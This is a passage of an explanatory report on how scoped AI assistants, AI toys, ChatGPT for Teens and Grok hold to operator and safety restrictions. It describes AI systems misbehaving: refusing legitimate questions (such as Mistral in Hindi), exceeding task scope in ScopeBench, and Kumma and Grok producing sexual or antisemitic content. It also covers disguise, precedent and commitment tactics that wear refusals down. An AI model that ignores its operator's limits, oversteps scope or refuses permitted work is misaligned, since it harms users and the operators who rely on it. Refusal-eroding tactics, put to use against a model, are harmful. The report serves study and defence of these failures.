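P-ground raised Llama-3.3 70B's score by 41 points, to 94.99, and Q-ground raised it by 23. With P-ground, the model refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. GPT-5 had less room to improve, and gained 2.85 points with P-ground and 3.13 with Q-ground. It still answered about a quarter of the disguised questions.

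The results include large losses, although Lei and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. With P-ground, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37% of legitimate English questions, down from 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 97% to 57%. Mistral 24B improved in English but accepted only 30% of legitimate questions in Chinese and 19% in Hindi. A bank that tested the reminder only in English would not discover that its assistant was rejecting most legitimate questions in Hindi.

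The reminders also told the model to say first whether it would answer, yes or no. Some of the improvement may come from forcing that decision rather than from renewed attention to the prompt. The disguises stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show how well a reminder would work against people who had adapted to it. Reminders are at least easy to add, and they did better here than the obvious alternative, fine-tuning, which lowered the scores of both models in the team's small trial.

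### After one success

An assistant that has answered one off-topic question may be more likely to answer another. The researchers gave five models, each acting as a human-resources assistant, a disguised off-topic question that the model had previously answered, and then asked another off-topic question in the same conversation. After the first question, Llama-3.3 70B refused 3% of disguised questions, down from 69%, and 53% of plain ones, down from almost 100%. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of plain questions, but it refused only 29% of disguised ones, down from 93%.

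Language models tend to continue the pattern in the preceding text, and here that text includes the assistant answering something it shouldn't. This result comes from only one assistant, apparently an unusually strict one, since Llama refused just 4% of disguised questions on average across all 21 assistants. But every model became easier to fool, so a success rate measured on single questions understates what a persistent user could get from them.

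When the researchers asked ordinary banking questions before an off-topic one, four of the five models refused the off-topic question somewhat less often. Qwen-3's refusal rate hardly changed.

### Training a model to rank instructions

A reminder repeats the operator's rules in the hope that the model will give them higher priority. Developers have also tried training models to prioritize those rules. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they gave the operator's text and the user's text the same priority. It compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges.

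They trained the model on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to give the same response it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting ones, they had a model write rules, such as never giving legal advice, and then messages that might trick an assistant into breaking them. They trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the trick, or to refuse if that left nothing sensible to say.

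An off-topic question counted as a conflict. In one example, a user asks a car-sales bot to explain the Navier-Stokes equation, which describes how fluids move. The bot's instructions don't forbid physics, but the question has nothing to do with cars, so the model should not answer it. Few of the open-weight models in OffTopicEval reliably declined off-topic questions, even when explicitly prohibited from answering them.

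Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, which improved its resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, though the training had included no jailbreaks. Simply writing the hierarchy into the system prompt worked much less well. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often when they resembled attacks, such as innocent questions about its own instructions.

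Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, later OpenAI work, define the hierarchy exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and work down from the highest level. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

BankHelper's operator limits it to replies about banking. A user who asks for Spanish narrows this further, to replies about banking in Spanish. A user who asks for a pizza recipe wants a reply the operator has ruled out, so the model should disregard the request. Disguised requests work because the rewording hides the conflict with the operator's limit, and the model can follow this rule only if it notices the conflict.

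Guo and colleagues taught the rule using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that pass a check. They chose very simple rules, such as avoiding a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could check the replies. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote attack messages, tested them on the current version of the model being trained, and revised them. Other training examples were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. When the researchers left those examples out, the model's helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

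The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on conflicts between an operator and a user, which matter most for a single-subject assistant, rose from 0.83 to 0.95. But its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. OpenAI built both the training and several of the tests, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

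The company also paid 127 people to attack the models. The bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, was shared among those who succeeded. They broke the original GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks and the trained version on 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained version and 33 against the original. Adding a second check on the trained model's answers lowered its rate to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues put the trained model's failure rate per attempt at 0.4%. If attempts were independent, at least one of 52 would succeed about 19% of the time. The observed rate was lower, at 11.7%, so the successes probably clustered on certain tasks or among certain attackers.

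Repeating the operator's instructions after the user's message, much as P-ground does, helped the original GPT-5-Mini. After training, such additions helped little and reduced general ability more, and some made the model less robust. OffTopicEval found a similar pattern, with a very large gain for Llama and a small one for GPT-5. Reminders seem most useful for models that haven't learned the hierarchy well.

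### Tests of newer models

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, found that six leading models could not reliably put the system prompt ahead of the user's instructions when the two conflicted, even on simple formatting. The models favoured certain kinds of instruction regardless of who gave them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and the rest favoured neither.

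Llama-3.1 8B was among the models that usually followed the user, and it also scored near the bottom of OffTopicEval, refusing only 25% of plain questions and under 2% of disguised ones. The researchers could predict from its internal activity whether it would follow the system prompt or the user in a given conflict, so that activity reflects something about the conflict even when the model obeys the user. By altering the activity, they raised the model's obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered only four conflicts, all about format, wording or style, and the method may not work for topic restrictions.

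The broadest recent test is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. Some of the system prompts forbid a topic, allow only one topic, or ban any mention of competitors. The user either asks outright for something forbidden or makes an indirect request likely to produce it. Models obeyed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time on average. When the conflicting instruction arrived in a tool's output, such as a retrieved email, they followed the user's instructions only 69.6% of the time.

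A rate of 84.6% is better than most of OffTopicEval's results on disguised questions, but the two can't be compared directly. IH-Benchmark mixes topic rules with rules about format, secrets and tools, and its indirect requests are milder than OffTopicEval's disguises. Each test is also a single user message, so the benchmark wouldn't detect the kind of collapse seen in the human-resources assistant after a first successful attempt. The variation between models is more informative, because overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so an operator's choice of model still matters a great deal.

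Assistants that act on their own also don't always follow written limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by going outside the scope set in their instructions, so the right response was to stop without finishing. Depending on the model, they stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of cases. An assistant that goes outside its scope in these tasks may break into a computer without permission, which is much more serious than answering an off-topic trivia question.

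*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, a paper from October 2026, develops training methods along the lines of IH-Challenge. It builds its examples from pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the right and wrong replies. Instructions like these are easy to check automatically. It is much harder to check whether a question about mortgages is about banking or tax, which a single-subject assistant must also get right.

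### Does a harmless answer mean lost control?

Lei and colleagues make a much stronger claim than their scores support. They argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and that its answer is a sign that its safety guardrails have been deactivated. If they are right, a bank whose assistant answers a question about prehistory should be alarmed about the assistant's safety.

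OffTopicEval included no harmful questions, so it provides no direct evidence that an assistant that answers off-topic questions would also answer harmful ones. Its results also show that an assistant's handling of plain off-topic questions can be a poor guide to its handling of disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain questions but refused 78% of the disguised ones. Qwen-3 235B answered under 1% of the plain questions but 71% of the disguised ones. If answering plain trivia meant that an assistant had lost control, Haiku should have been easier to fool than Qwen.

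There is good reason to expect harmful questions to differ as well. The rule against discussing prehistory exists only in the operator's prompt, whereas a model's refusal to help with weapons comes mainly from the developer's training and applies whatever the operator has written. Haiku may have answered a trivia question because the answer would hurt nobody. That broke the operator's rule, but it doesn't suggest that Haiku would help build a bomb.

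The best evidence for the claim comes from IH-Challenge. After training on rules about words and PINs, and with a safety policy in its system prompt, GPT-5-Mini gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% before. Better obedience to trivial instructions carried over to serious ones, but the serious ones were also in the system prompt. The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a model which ignores one of the operator's rules may well ignore others.

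An operator who sees BankHelper chatting about prehistory has reason to check whether it also breaks its prompt's rules against collecting PINs and giving investment advice. The operator has to test those rules directly, because McCauley and colleagues found that models can follow one type of instruction well and another badly.

Lei and colleagues also cite the case in which Air Canada had to honour an offer made by its chatbot. An airline's chatbot is meant to answer questions about fares, so a perfect score on off-topic questions would not have prevented this. A customer whose banking assistant won't discuss prehistory can ask any general chatbot instead, and the bank loses nothing. If the assistant does answer, the bank mainly faces a larger computing bill and perhaps some embarrassment.

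Researchers could settle much of this by asking the same 21 assistants harmful questions as well as the harmless off-topic ones, then checking whether the models that answer more of one kind also answer more of the other.

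## AI toys and children's versions in long conversations

Most tests of single-subject assistants cover one question and one answer, but a child may talk to a toy for an hour. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests that compared AI toys' answers early in a conversation with their later ones. The difference was greatest in a teddy bear called Kumma.

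### Kumma's first minutes and its later ones

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys: Kumma, made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name; and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. They could fully test only the other three because Robot MINI couldn't hold an internet connection. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model through a web page.

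Adult researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, both at the start of a conversation and later in longer sessions of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

Early in conversations, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence or refer the user to an adult. When asked what cocaine was, Kumma called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. It was less careful about household dangers. One plain question about knives, pills, matches or plastic bags was enough for it to say where to find them, sometimes while advising the user to ask a grown-up. Miko 3 also told its supposed five-year-old user where matches might be after one such question.

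Kumma's responses were worse in long conversations. In a session that began with Peppa Pig, a researcher introduced the word "kink", and the bear explained several sexual fetishes and asked which the user would like to explore. In other sessions of up to an hour, it gave more graphic detail and raised sexual scenarios that nobody had mentioned. The researchers were persistent in at least one of these conversations and concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions, but much of the escalation came from the bear.

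Curio's Grok kept to its limits much better than Kumma. It readily discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but it refused to give the user's imaginary warrior any weapons, even late in the conversation. Conversation length alone therefore doesn't explain Kumma's behaviour.

Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but only after the researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral. News reports tended to obscure which model gave the advice. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), for instance, mentions the match advice in explaining why OpenAI acted against the toy's maker. A parent who changed the model in the bear's settings would have been reconfiguring a restricted assistant, probably without realizing it.

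### Suspension, return and retest

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies, which require companies that build on its models to keep minors safe. FoloToy's chief executive Larry Wang told CNN the company would conduct a safety audit. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that FoloToy withdrew its AI toys from sale.

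The withdrawal was brief and perhaps incomplete. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that Kumma was still available for $99 on FoloToy's website, which said the bear now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. After FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales, Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 on the page where owners choose a model. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, according to the Particle.news digest *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*.

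PIRG retested the bear in December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that Kumma no longer taught children how to light matches or explained kinks. FoloToy said it had upgraded its content moderation and added new rules, and it had apparently changed the model too, so it's unclear from the retest which change helped. This matters because a filter could keep working after the next model change, whereas an improvement that came from the model would disappear if FoloToy or a customer selected a worse one.

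### Why a longer conversation is harder

OpenAI had described the general problem in August 2025, before the Kumma report. In a statement quoted by Murray and colleagues, it said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that over a long one "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It didn't say how quickly. There are at least two plausible reasons for the degradation.

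One is that the operator's instructions become a small part of what the model reads. If the instructions take up s words and each exchange adds e words, then after n exchanges their share of the text is:

share = s / (s + n × e)

If a toy has 400 words of instructions and each question and answer together add 100 words, the instructions make up 80% of the text after one exchange, 29% after ten and about 6% after sixty, which might be an hour of play. The instructions' influence doesn't fall in strict proportion to their share of the text, because a model can learn to give the operator's instructions extra weight wherever they appear. But the growing conversation also affects each new answer.

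The other reason is that the assistant's earlier answers become precedents. Once Kumma has explained one sexual term, the conversation it is continuing includes a teddy bear that explains sexual terms, so explaining another is a natural next step. In the OffTopicEval experiments, which tested a harmless version of this, one off-topic answer generally weakened later refusals much more than permitted questions did. Those conversations were short, but they suggest that precedents may weaken refusals more than length itself does. Precedents would also explain why the toy Grok could talk for a long time without getting worse, since it had no bad precedent to follow if it never gave a first bad answer.

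*Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether techniques that persuade people also change a model's compliance, and found a similar effect. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Each request either used one of seven persuasion techniques, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, or was a matched version without the technique. The model complied with 33.3% of the requests without a technique and 72.0% of those with one.

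The technique closest to Kumma's case was commitment, in which the user first gets the model to agree to something milder. This raised compliance from about 19% to 100% for the insult and from about 1% to 100% for the drug question. Continuing the pattern of the conversation would be enough to produce this result, whether or not the model feels bound by what it agreed to earlier.

The experiment used only two requests and one small model, and the effects were much weaker in a pilot with the full GPT-4o. The conversations were also very short, so the experiment tested the effect of one precedent rather than an hour of them. Still, one toy on the market is advertised as using the same small model.

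### More toys, and a memory that lasts

In December 2025, PIRG tested the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that the bunny took about twenty minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for Kumma, and that the researchers had to push it harder.

In PIRG's tests of seven toys for its 2026 report, the bunny failed again after about twenty minutes. A second toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, lasted 30 to 40 minutes before it became sexually explicit. Both toys at first responded as if to a child but later lost that context, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. These times are only rough measures of how strong the toys' restrictions are, because they depend on how soon the researchers raised a difficult subject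 and how hard they pressed. A toy that fails after twenty minutes of steering might last for hours with a child who doesn't raise such subjects.

The panda also kept a long-term memory and could resume a conversation even a month later. Once its safeguards had weakened, turning it off and on did not restore them. If an older brother spent an evening provoking the toy, a younger child who picked it up afterwards could therefore continue the conversation with the safeguards still weakened.

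Miko 3 had roughly the opposite design in the 2025 tests. It usually retained nothing from one prompt to the next, so when a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, it couldn't answer. This makes the toy a duller companion, but it also prevents earlier bad replies from influencing later ones. Its maker has since let parents switch off the chatbot and keep the prepared games and stories, which is a more dependable restriction than any instruction to a language model.

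Questions about dangerous objects remained a weakness in both short and long conversations. CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* reports that all seven toys gave some information on where to find such objects, and two gave steps for lighting a match. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* says that PIRG found improvements in Kumma and Miko 3. It also describes a toy yeti that mostly avoided mature subjects but suggested where to find dangerous things. "Where are the knives?" sounds like an ordinary household question, and a general model can reasonably answer it for an adult. The toy has to detect that the answer is wrong for a child, even though nothing in the wording is offensive.

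Some criticism of these toys would apply even if their content restrictions always held. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that assesses media and technology for families, advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, partly because the toys are designed to create emotional attachment. Curio replied that it shared the group's concern and had worked with an outside organisation on children's online safety, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

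### ChatGPT for Teens

Toy makers are operators who depend on another company's model, whereas OpenAI controls both the model and the product in ChatGPT for Teens, which it made the default in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Its restrictions cover sexual content, violence, suicide and eating disorders, and parents who link their accounts can ask for alerts about dangerous conversations.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after its launch, and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The detailed results were more mixed. The chatbot refused sexual role-play and romance, and its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). It also withheld advice that could encourage an eating disorder. An assistant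 can handle most of these cases correctly by refusing.

ChatGPT for Teens did worse where the restriction required it to do something. The institute wrote 390 mental-health prompts, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the earlier version gave a hotline number for 33% of those and the teen version for 23%. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. OpenAI had rewritten its rules for teenagers for the launch to strengthen protection, but the new configuration seems to have weakened part of it. Other changes OpenAI made between the two versions, including any to the underlying model, could also have contributed to the drop.

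OpenAI had said that the model should not claim to be a teenager's friend, but this restriction was weak too. When a tester wrote that other friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied sympathetically and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply breaks no topic ban, and a filter for sexual or violent words would let it through.

To check whether parents would be alerted, testers posing as teenagers spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts. No alerts arrived, though a handful did in the wider testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which can take several hours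 after the accounts are linked. If so, the result is weak evidence about families who linked their accounts months ago, but it shows that alerts can fail to arrive on the first evening after a worried parent sets up the controls.

The institute has competing interests. Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Common Sense Media also sponsored a new California law on chatbots and children, and a finding that current safeguards fail strengthens the case for that law.

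OpenAI reported the same day that fewer than 2% of teenage users had spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT. That is reassuring about typical use, but a small percentage can still be many people. Nearly 1.2 million teenagers used just one of ChatGPT's learning features in a single week, and 1% of them would be 12,000 people. The teenagers who talk longest may also be the ones who most need safeguards.

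### When a child uses an adult's account

The teen restrictions apply only if the system treats the user as a teenager. Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), a press release strongly critical of OpenAI, says adult accounts in the institute's tests stayed adult even after the user claimed to be 13. The Los Angeles Times also lists age assurance among the tests that ChatGPT failed.

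A child can get around an age restriction by using a family computer that is still logged in to a parent's account. OpenAI could move an account to the teen version whenever someone mentions being 13, but it would then restrict some adults who were joking, quoting a child or writing fiction. Restricting only the current conversation would affect those adults less, but it would do little about a child who never mentions their age. For such children, OpenAI has to rely on its age-predicting classifier, which must detect from the account's use that the current user isn't its owner.

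### Who checks the toy makers

OpenAI suspended FoloToy after a consumer group published its findings. For a March 2026 report, PIRG examined an earlier stage, when a developer first gets access to a model, by going through the sign-up process at five companies. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use the model or whether the product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes.

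The companies' written terms are sometimes much stricter than this. Google bars developers from using its Gemini API in products for people under 18, yet Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that Miko's robots and another brand of talking toy use it. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets toy makers build products for them on the same models. OpenAI is best placed to know how its models behave in long conversations, but it has left much of the responsibility to firms that may have spent little time writing the models' instructions.

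Shops have acted faster than legislators. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for toys that PIRG criticised in 2026, though Amazon said it removed them to review the claims. US senators wrote to toy companies in December 2025 and asked the administration to act in March 2026. California's new Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, includes requirements on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance. OpenAI endorsed the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents are suing the company. Safe on Social reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and that the company had misled parents. Courts have not yet ruled on those claims.

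### What a few conversations can establish

A single explicit conversation with a teddy bear may be reason enough to withdraw a product aimed at small children, but it doesn't show how often such conversations happen in homes. PIRG describes its published answers as a sample and notes that the toys sometimes answered the same question differently. To estimate a failure rate, the group, which used adult testers, would need to talk to the toys the way children do and count every conversation, including the uneventful ones.

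Passing a small test is even weaker evidence. If a toy fails in one long conversation out of ten, it has about a 35% chance of getting through ten independent ones without failing. A toy that behaved well for a few researchers could easily misbehave in thousands of homes, because even a low failure rate makes some failures likely over that many conversations. PIRG's good results for Curio's Grok should therefore count for less than its bad results for Kumma.

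The alert test is informative even though it covered only a dozen accounts. If the system had alerted parents in half of such conversations, twelve tests in a row without an alert would have been almost impossible, and even at an alert rate of 20% this would happen only about 7% of the time. But this assumes that the alerts were switched on, which OpenAI disputes. Repeating the test after waiting a day from linking the accounts would settle that, whereas testing more accounts in the same way would not.

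A better toy test would also separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what was said in it. Researchers could ask the same forbidden question at the start of a fresh conversation, after an hour of harmless chat, and after an hour that included one bad answer, repeating each test often enough to compare the rates of bad answers. If the harmless hour made little difference, toy makers could concentrate on preventing or deleting the first bad answer. If it made a large difference, they would have reason to end even harmless conversations after a few minutes.

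## Grok: edited instructions and restrictions that differed between apps

The chatbot Grok changed abruptly twice in 2025 after edits to its written instructions, far more abruptly than Kumma did when PIRG's researchers picked another model from a menu. This Grok, unlike the toy rocket, belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which both trains and configures the model. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag the @grok account for a public reply or talk to Grok in private, and Grok also has its own app and website. xAI has marketed it from the start as a chatbot that answers what others refuse, so its restrictions are looser than most. In January 2026, those restrictions also began to differ between these interfaces.

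### An edit in May and an edit in July

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast's X account asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered, then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that Grok also brought up South Africa in response to a video of a cat drinking water and a question about SpongeBob SquarePants.

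This lasted a few hours. xAI then said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's rules. xAI did not name the person or explain how the change was made. Grok wrote that it had been instructed to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real and to reflect this even in answers to unrelated questions. As *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns, a model's descriptions of its own instructions are unreliable, but this one is consistent with Grok's behavior.

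xAI reversed the edit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. This time it promised extra checks on prompt changes and constant monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online.

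In those first published prompts, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. In early July it went further, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, dates the edit to the weekend of 4 July, and Fortune (2025) dates it to Monday 7 July.

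By Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI froze the account's replies and removed the line about political incorrectness. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". People could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

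xAI blamed a different piece of text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions it had stopped using. They were live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm the next day. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the instructions also led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. xAI said it had removed the code responsible and restructured the system, and that the underlying model had not contributed to the problem.

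Musk's own explanations were different. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a post from a few days later, in which he said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly launched its next model, Grok 4. She thought a proper fix would probably require retraining, and Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her calling filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids".

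Some of these explanations are compatible. An edit to the instructions can trigger an outburst that a differently trained model would not have produced, and a bot instructed to match its users' tone will look too compliant. But Ringer's suspicion conflicts with xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model, and outsiders could not determine which was right. xAI doesn't seem to have considered the "politically incorrect" line the main cause, because it soon put the line back. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the published prompt for Grok 4.

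### How one line affects unrelated answers

If Grok described the May instruction correctly, it was about one subject but applied to every question, because the model reads its system prompt each time. The July instructions described a kind of speaker rather than a subject. A model trained on much of the internet has probably learned what else people write when they boast of offending the politically correct. The instructions would then make all of that more likely, including opinions nobody at xAI had asked for.

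Instructions can also weaken each other. xAI allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated, but also told it to presume that the media were biased. Much of the published evidence against conspiracy theories comes from the media, so this presumption weakened the safeguard. The old instruction to mirror the tone of posts did more damage. Posts would have no authority in a hierarchy like OpenAI's, but xAI's instruction gave every post some authority over how Grok spoke, so users could make Grok more extreme by writing extreme posts.

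An operator who tests an edit only on the subject it mentions will therefore miss much of its effect. In a fuller text of its July statement, reposted on the page *Groks instructies*, xAI said that it tests changes to the @grok bot before release and runs numerous evaluations on each new model before connecting it. Evaluating the model wouldn't have caught a fault in the text sent to it. Running a few hundred ordinary questions through the finished product before and after each edit might have caught it. The podcast's question about Henderson alone would have caught the May edit.

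Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model. Because of that speed, one unauthorized person could change what Grok told people all over X in May, and xAI could undo the edit within hours.

### What outsiders can check in a published prompt

Because xAI had published its prompts, outsiders could compare the May and July versions while the antisemitic posts were still appearing. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out on Bluesky that the "politically incorrect" line had been removed, and suggested that the line might have caused the posts, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. Among the major AI companies checked for *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI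 and Anthropic were two of the few whose prompts were public in May 2025.

However, Grok's published prompts did not include the text that xAI later blamed. The programmer Simon Willison searched their history and could not find the sentence about offending people who are politically correct. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new one automatically on deployment. Otherwise, readers can examine only the text a company chooses to post, which may have led them to suspect the wrong line in July.

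Even a complete prompt doesn't explain everything a chatbot does. Soon after its launch, Grok 4 began searching for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, though no published instruction told it to. Publishing the prompt was useful here because it suggested that the cause lay elsewhere. Willison's explanation is that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, in The Decoder, considers this the most likely explanation. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about its own "MechaHitler" posts, and repeated the name. xAI then added a line to the prompt, quoted by Willison (2025), requiring Grok's answers to come from its own "independent analysis".

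Publishing the instructions would be most useful for experiments. A researcher with developer access could ask the same questions with and without a suspect line and measure the difference in the answers, much as Lei and colleagues did with their banking and booking assistants. This works only if the published instructions are the ones in use and the researcher can access the same model.

### Image limits on X and in private

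The second episode began with Grok Imagine, an image and video generator launched in 2025 that had a "spicy mode" for adult content. At the end of December, Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter photos other people had posted on X, and many users asked for sexualized versions, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Some of the images showed children. Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors, and X promised zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, according to Anews' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Musk's denial covered only nudity, but many of the reports concerned children in revealing clothes or sexual poses.

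The company first limited image generation and editing to paying users, which Virginia's attorney general later said had only made the abuse profitable (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). In mid-January it said it would refuse to edit real people into swimwear and similar clothes, and would block such images where they were illegal, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, confirmed that X had acted to stop people making intimate images with the Grok account.

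Journalists then tried the other interfaces. On 16 January Reuters found that Grok had cut back such images in public posts but still made them on demand in private, according to Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026). Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test, in which nine reporters gave Grok a series of requests. According to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*, they used photos of themselves and told Grok that the people shown had not consented or were especially vulnerable. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* gives the counts from both rounds and mentions a check by MediaNama, an Indian technology publication.

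The last two limits in the table come from an update that Ofcom published in October 2026. By then xAI had been renamed SpaceXAI, and it has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

| Date | Limit | Interface | What others found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Only paying users can generate or edit images | Grok on X | MediaNama still got results from Grok's X account, though these varied between paid accounts (Particle.news; date of test not given) |
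| Mid-January | No edits showing real people in revealing clothes; blocks where such images are illegal | The Grok account on X | Fewer public images, but the private chatbot still made them on 16 January (Free Malaysia Today). It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in a later round (Particle.news) |
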